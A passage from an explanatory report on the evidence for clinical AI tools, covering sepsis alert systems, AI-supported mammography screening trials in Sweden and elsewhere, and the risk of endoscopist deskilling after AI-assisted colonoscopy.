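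These results leave out some of the patients who most need an alert, because the study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics and so excluded anyone whose sepsis clinicians never recognised. The definition may also set the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed cases based on eight real patients and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the formal onset. A model that predicts the formal onset two hours ahead could therefore alert staff five hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

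### Prompt confirmation and survival

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks clinicians to record whether they think a flagged patient has sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

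Nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Freethink gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which might answer alerts late and also provide worse care. In the hypothetical figures below, prompt confirmation has no effect on survival in either ward:

| Deaths | Well-staffed ward | Overstretched ward | Both wards |
|---|---|---|---|
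| Confirmed within three hours | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 1,200 (13.3%) |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 20 of 200 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |

Across both wards, mortality looks 24% lower with prompt confirmation only because the better ward confirms more alerts on time. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but they could not adjust for differences missing from the records. The bias could also make prompt confirmation look less beneficial than it is, since clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients.

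*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) overstates this study by calling it a trial that showed reduced mortality. The study compared faster and slower responses to TREWS, so it cannot show how many patients would have died without the tool.

Bayesian Health sells a sepsis tool based on this work. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the tool on 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). It found the tool "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, a standard that does not require a trial showing that the tool saves lives.

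*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* is a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a tool that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. EMS1 reports that 9.5% of patients with sepsis died while the tool was in use, compared with 11.4% predicted from earlier data, which is the source of the widely reported 17% reduction. The study's weakness is that more than half of this reduction depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen, because the adjusted rate for earlier patients was 10.3%.

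### Randomised trials

The largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, SCREEN, took place in five Saudi hospitals and used a simple rule instead of an AI model. Arabi and colleagues published the trial, which covered 60,055 ward patients, in 2025. According to Critical Care Reviews, an alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. All wards began with silent alerts, and the researchers then switched on visible ones ward by ward in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

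In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, it was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Adjustment mattered because patients with visible alerts mostly came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. The benefit is plausible, but the estimate depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

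The alerts may also have caused some harm. Among flagged patients, 81% started new antibiotics during their ward stay when alerts were visible, compared with 72% when they were silent. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, were 30% higher, and the adjusted odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher. But fewer patients acquired multidrug-resistant bacteria.

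Results on treatment times vary. In a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, described in the 2026 review, a warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital (24.1 of 28, against 22.5). In a Thai hospital, an AI alert cut the median time from 50 to 46 minutes and raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60% to 68%. Staff there were already fast, so there was less time to save.

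Another stepped-wedge trial, by Scott and colleagues, found that a visible septic-shock alert had almost no effect on early sepsis treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports early treatment rates of 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it. Time to antibiotics did not materially change either.

### Alert fatigue

About six in seven sepsis alerts at the Boston hospitals were false. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would therefore usually be right, but might not learn for hours that a dismissed alert was correct.

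In the Saudi trial, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%. If staff at the Boston hospitals acknowledged 73% of alerts, they would review about 15 of the 20 cases that the tool flags per 1,000 visits. Mirugwe gives a rate of 13% for Epic's alerts at one health system in 2023. At that rate, the Boston staff would review fewer than three of the 20 cases. The 13% figure is doubtful because the paper Mirugwe cites for it compares early warning scores.

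Acknowledging an alert is also easier than acting on it. In the Saudi trial, only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is, within 12 hours of a visible alert, compared with 10% after a silent alert. Some patients will not have needed the test, but the gap between the 73% acknowledgement rate and the 14% testing rate suggests that many acknowledgements changed little.

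Clinicians responded to more of the TREWS alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that they evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so an alert was much more likely to be worth their time. After clinicians gave feedback, the developers had changed the tool to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably reduced false alerts, but it also delays some correct ones.

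Cleveland Clinic (2025) reported a tenfold drop in false alerts and a 46% rise in identified cases when it piloted Bayesian Health's tool. These are the hospital's own figures, and they don't measure patient outcomes.

Hospitals can also mute further alerts about a patient for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model did little better than chance at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, because a false alert soon after admission could silence a correct one closer to the onset of sepsis.

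### Differences between hospitals and over time

All four health systems in the 2026 evaluation had adjusted Epic's new model to their own patients, and it still performed differently at each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
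| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the tool would catch well under 60% of Michigan's cases. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when the model cannot give a reliable score. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the tool caught from 60% to about 42%.

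Michigan had over twice as much sepsis as MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were right because the model's specificity was much lower at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model has more difficulty with complex patients and with sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, also reports worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Many of these patients probably have abnormal vital signs or blood tests for reasons other than sepsis.

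Age has a similar effect within a single health system. At the Boston hospitals, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, but specificity was 68% in the older group and 99% in the younger. Alerts were right 14% of the time for older patients and 23% of the time for younger ones.

An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget journalist Vaidya that the company advises customers to test and customise sepsis models locally. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce these tools without doing so.

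A local test can also go out of date because the mix of patients changes, as it did during the pandemic. The alerts can also distort later tests. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, a patient with organ dysfunction from another cause may meet the definition of sepsis, and a false alert will count as correct. But if a correct alert leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition, and the alert will count as false.

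Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the four health systems adopted the new model, which suggests any such distortion was small. Running both versions silently would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers could not do this because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

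## Sorting and reading mammograms in Swedish breast screening

The AI tool in Swedish breast screening mostly reduces work, whereas a sepsis alert gives hospital staff another patient to assess. If the tool gives a mammogram (a breast X-ray) a low score, one radiologist reads it instead of two.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each examination, since each may notice a cancer that the other misses. In the southern region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

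European guidelines recommend double reading, but breast radiologists are scarce and the second reading finds few extra cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads almost 2,300 examinations for each additional cancer. Their trial, MASAI, tested whether an AI tool could pick out the examinations that need a second radiologist.

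### How the tool sorts examinations

The tool is Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including some in which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. In the trial, the reading went as follows:

1. Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. An examination that scores 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist, and one that scores 10 goes to two.
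3. The radiologist sees the score from the start, both in the worklist and next to the images, but reads the images without any marks on them.
4. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then turns on marks that point to suspicious areas, each with its own score.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting.

The software also flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall women with this flag unless it was obviously wrong.

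Lång and colleagues published the results by score for the first 39,996 women screened with the tool:

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Two radiologists also read the examinations of the other 306 women, which the software had failed to score.

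A second reading of the examinations in the top row could have found very few additional cancers, unless the first radiologist was missing most of the cancers there. That remains possible, because the table includes only cancers that radiologists found. In earlier studies, the same software gave nearly 90% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45% of those that screening missed. The trial therefore also had to count the missed cancers.

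### More cancers found with fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the tool or to standard double reading. Only 172 women opted out. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, and they knew which group it was as they read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the final results.

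| | Standard double reading | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with the tool (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Recalls rose by 83 and detected cancers by 76, so there were only seven more false alarms.

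The 44% saving is in the number of readings, because the researchers did not measure time. The saving in time may be smaller, since the tool mostly removed second readings of low-risk examinations, which are probably quicker than average.

The first analysis, of about 80,000 women, had found a 20% increase in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase in the full trial was 29%, so it must have been over 50% among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had grown used to the tool and trusted it more. But the difference between the earlier and later women is small enough to be due to chance.

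### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that are diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because it is harder to improve than the detection rate. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises the detection rate but does not reduce the number of interval cancers.

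The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is unacceptably worse than the old one. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much of radiologists' time the tool might save. For the new method to pass, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the old method's had to lie below 1.20.

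The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the tool narrowly passed. The data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction (*p* = 0.41).

Press coverage often omits that the reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* says the Swedish study found a reduction. Women in the trial had 82 interval cancers with the tool and 93 without it, which is 12% fewer, but this does not show that the tool prevents interval cancers in general. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives the 12% figure but notes that it is not significant. By the standard formula,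 a trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

The same caution applies to Lund University's report of 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes with the tool, based on 43 cases against 59. A confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from about 50% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

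The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is not independent evidence that the tool reduces interval cancers. In a screening trial:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with the tool and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers.

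Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the group screened with the tool. Some of the difference may be chance. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing and would otherwise have been found at a later screening, but others might never have caused harm. If that were true of all 65, excluding them would reduce the tool group's sensitivity to 77%.

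### A German study in which radiologists chose

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, is much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found cancer in 6.7 women per 1,000 with the tool and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The number of recalls was about the same.

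Two radiologists read every examination in both groups, so PRAIM did not test sorting between single and double reading. The software, from the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they cleared an examination the software had rated highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

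Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as the lack of a synchronised zoom in Vara's viewer for much of the study, but this moved cancers into the comparison group. If every radiologist had always done this, the group with the tool would have contained almost no cancers, and the tool would have looked useless however good it was.

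The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the tool and 6.0 without it, a difference of 8%. More than half of the reported 17.6% difference comes from adjusting for the radiologists' choices. To make this adjustment, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be read with the tool, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the tool as without it.

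The adjustment was in the right direction, and the researchers tested it in simulations. They also ran a check in which the tool should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, so they could have missed a sizeable bias. The method also cannot correct for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist changing viewers because an image looked difficult.

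The safety net gives more direct evidence that the tool helped. It alerted radiologists to 2,233 examinations they had cleared. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, and 204 women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, since the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged "normal".

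### Why misleading suggestions did not ruin the results

Experiments show that a wrong suggestion can easily mislead someone reading a mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

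| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy after a correct suggestion | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience offered only partial protection. Wrong advice did similar damage to the Los Angeles caseworkers' answers on easy questions.

MASAI could succeed despite this weakness because its workflow limits the harm a wrong score can do. If the tool gives a healthy woman a 10, the usual result is a second reading, which she would have had anyway under the old system. If it gives a woman with cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads her images. That radiologist may be less alert because of the score, but few cancers are in low-scored examinations. Radiologists found six cancers in the examinations scored 1 to 7. If low scores had caused them to overlook half of the cancers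 there, they would have missed another six. In the same part of the trial, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the group with the tool than in the comparison group.

The researchers also wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and to search harder when it was high. But they kept the marks hidden until radiologists had read the images themselves, so the marks could help them find something they had missed without influencing their first reading.

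Radiologists also used their own judgment. They recalled only 39% of the women whose examinations the tool flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of the first 189 such women they recalled, 136 had cancer. Nobody has published how many of the women they did not recall later developed cancer, so they may have relied on the tool too little in some of these cases.

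A Scottish study did more to keep the tool from influencing the normal reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which included 10,889 women. Radiologists saw the tool's output only if it flagged a woman for recall after normal double reading had cleared her. This happened 1,345 times. After a further review, they recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. This added 10% to the 106 cancers found by normal reading.

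That is about 122 reviews for each extra cancer, but 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Used this way, the tool cannot make a radiologist miss a cancer that they would have found without it, but it adds work. Using a simulation, the researchers estimated that also having the tool replace some second readings could cut the total number of readings by up to 31%. The simulation assumed that radiologists would read just as carefully when they knew nobody would check their work.

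### Trials and national decisions in 2026

In a Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* compared standard double reading with a strategy that left low-risk examinations to the software alone and had two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial applied both strategies to the same 31,301 women, and the second reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

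If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists in the first part of MASAI would have done about a third as many readings and found 238 cancers instead of 244. But for three-quarters of the women, no radiologist would have had a chance to notice a mistake by the software.

England's EDITH trial is testing another arrangement, in which software would replace the second human reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million trial, launched in November, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

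Some evidence for this arrangement already comes from Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The review calculates an average effect across ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study but advises against using it, because the three studies addressed different questions. In the Korean programme, for example, only one radiologist normally reads each examination.

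Some health services are adopting AI-supported screening without waiting for more trials. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it, and de Vries and colleagues note that Denmark's Capital Region uses it routinely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while recalls fell by about 20%.

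Other countries are at an earlier stage. In May, New Zealand's health minister announced that the country was moving towards buying and validating an AI tool as a second reader (Sowerby, 2026, *A second set of eyes for BreastScreen Aotearoa*). In October, The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reported that Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology.

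### Overdiagnosis and later screening rounds

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She may then have surgery or other treatment she does not need. The risk is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

Earlier software for marking mammograms gives reason for caution. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it increased detection of in situ cancers by 34% but did not increase detection of invasive ones. Such software also increased false alarms.

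The MASAI results are better than those from PRAIM. Of the 76 additional cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive, most of them small. The other 23 were in situ, and there was no increase in the low-grade type, which is least likely to progress. In PRAIM, in situ cancers made up more than half of the increase. Their detection rate rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in the detection rate of invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

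Later screening rounds could help show whether the tool mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier or mostly finds harmless ones. If it mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, women screened with it should have fewer cancers, particularly advanced ones, at their next screening, whereas finding mostly harmless ones will hardly change the number of advanced cancers. Detection could also fall after the first round, once the tool has found the slow-growing cancers that had built up unnoticed.

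The way radiologists read mammograms may also change over several screening rounds. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence that the AI is safe could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. A radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year with scores of 1 to 7 would find about one cancer. Finding so few makes it hard to stay alert and could in time weaken the radiologist's skill.

### Other radiologists, machines and women

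All the MASAI readings took place at one unit, with one brand of mammography machine and one version of one AI tool. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that less experienced radiologists would be more likely to follow a wrong score, so the MASAI results may not hold in a programme that relies on them.

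A tool's results can also change with the mammography machines. In Aberdeen, the tool recommended recalling 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of a software update to the machines. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's tool in the British National Health Service. On past mammograms, the tool caught 54% of cancers and the first radiologist caught 44%, counting cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. But when the researchers ran it silently at 12 sites, its scores had shifted, and they had to recalibrate the threshold for recall.

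The MASAI researchers did not record race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics do not routinely collect this information. Up to 35% of the women eligible for screening there have an immigrant background, so the trial included many women from minorities, but it cannot show whether the tool worked equally well for them. The study of Google's tool found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but it tested a different product and measured the accuracy of the software alone, not of the decisions radiologists make with it.

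## Colonoscopy in Poland and the loss of unaided skill

Radiologists who use AI in breast screening for years could become worse at reading mammograms without it. The most direct evidence of such deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths called polyps.

### How the tool marks polyps

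The endoscopist guides the camera to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. During withdrawal, detection software watches the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious, as ASGBI's *The AI in the room* explains. The endoscopist decides whether a box contains a polyp worth removing. Developers train the software on large collections of colonoscopy images and video in which people have marked the polyps. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot detect a polyp behind a fold if the endoscopist never looks there.

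Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer over several years. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of them in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. The usual measure of an endoscopist's thoroughness is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Versus Standard Colonoscopy* cites evidence that each additional percentage point in this rate lowers a patient's risk of fatal bowel cancer after the examination by about 5%.

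### More small polyps, and divided guidelines

Patient Care Online's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* describes a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants. The adenoma detection rate was 44.8% with an AI tool and 37.4% without one. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and few of those would become cancer.

Endoscopists using an AI tool also remove more harmless polyps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* puts the increase at 11% to 39% and notes that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer or deaths from it. Patients with more polyps need more follow-up. The model used in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025) predicts 635 extra surveillance colonoscopies per 10,000 people.

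Endoscopists who already find many adenomas seem to gain less from AI. In a trial of 1,373 people described in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the detection rate was 54.7% with the tool and 53.9% without it. The tool did help them find more sessile serrated lesions, which are easy to miss and can also become cancerous. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a similar pattern among experienced endoscopists in several countries.

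Guideline bodies disagree about how to act on this evidence. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues weakly advise against routine use of the tools in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The American Gastroenterological Association worked from the same evidence review, according to The Hospitalist (2025), but makes no recommendation either way. European endoscopists, who also drew on that work, weakly favour the tools in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. In England, the health guidance body NICE conditionally recommended five of the tools in November 2025.

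### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection tool in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the tool was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from tool-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, while staff were getting used to it.

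The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

| | Before the tool | Afterwards, tool off | Afterwards, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |

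Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the usual link between detection and fatal cancer held, a fall of that size would raise patients' risk of fatal cancer by about a third. The actual increase is probably smaller, because endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before.

### Whether the tool caused the fall

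The date determined whether the tool was used, so endoscopists could not reserve it for difficult patients. But the main comparison is between two periods, and the study lacked a comparison group of centres that never introduced the tool. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result.

The recorded differences between patients explain little of the fall. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection by about half a percentage point, since men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have reduced it. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so even a ten-point drop in the share of older patients would account for only two percentage points of the six-point fall. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma.

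Unrecorded differences are a bigger concern. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. These diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the researchers did not know the reason for referral in 37% of cases.

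The results with the tool on make this explanation more plausible. In an earlier trial, the same tool raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the Polish endoscopists were as good as ever and their new patients had fewer adenomas, the 25.3% rate with the tool would imply an unaided rate of about 21%, close to the 22.4% they achieved. But the figures also fit a decline in the endoscopists' performance both with and without the tool. An endoscopist who inspects the bowel less carefully will miss polyps even with the tool on, because some never come into view.

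Much of the fall also came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points. Because there were so few endoscopists and their rates changed by such different amounts, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

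The researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters such as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), and said that better studies must establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. Concern about deskilling is much better documented than deskilling itself. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

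### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted those in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

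| | Before | With the tool | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group showed a significant change in unaided detection. This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. For the experienced group, the interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the additional adenomas the Polish endoscopists missed may have been mostly small, since the number of advanced adenomas they found stayed about the same.

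The Polish endoscopists were also still switching between aided and unaided days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the tool altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after endoscopists stop using the tool.

The Japanese endoscopists in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) did keep switching between working with and without the tool, because their hospital installed it in half of its endoscopy rooms. Their unaided detection did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, points out that this was a single centre and that the researchers included developers of the tool. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 in the Polish study were experienced.

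Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a different cause for concern in the Japanese data. Endoscopists without the tool found more invasive cancers, so Henry and East suspect that the tool's boxes distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without the tool and 16 with it, among 2,356 patients in each group. The counts of high-grade adenomas are nearly equal, at 79 and 72. The published percentages make that gap look larger, apparently because they are shares of all the lesions found, and endoscopists with the tool found more lesions. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, and large cancers are the lesions an endoscopist is least likely to overlook.

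### Attention or ability

Budzyń and colleagues think that regular use of the tool made endoscopists less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when a detection tool was on, which suggests that they waited for the tool to draw a box instead of searching the whole image. That change occurred while the tool was in use, so it could explain the Polish result only if the habit persisted on days when endoscopists knew no box would appear.

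People may also search less carefully when they expect help. In a mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, readers detected fewer cancers when they expected support from a detection tool. Less careful searching could explain errors on days with the tool, but again not on days without it, unless it had become a habit.

The third possibility is that endoscopists lose ability through lack of practice. Budzyń and colleagues compare their finding with aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But three months seems too short for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a polyp. The researchers argue similarly that experienced endoscopists' skills would not have changed so quickly for reasons unrelated to the tool. If the Polish decline was real, a lapse in attention is therefore the more likely cause, and it should be easier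 to reverse than a loss of ability.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the degradation of abilities that a clinician already had. A trainee who has always worked with a tool may never acquire those abilities, and so cannot recover them when the tool is off. The same may be true of newer hotline staff in Allegheny County, who have always had a risk score.

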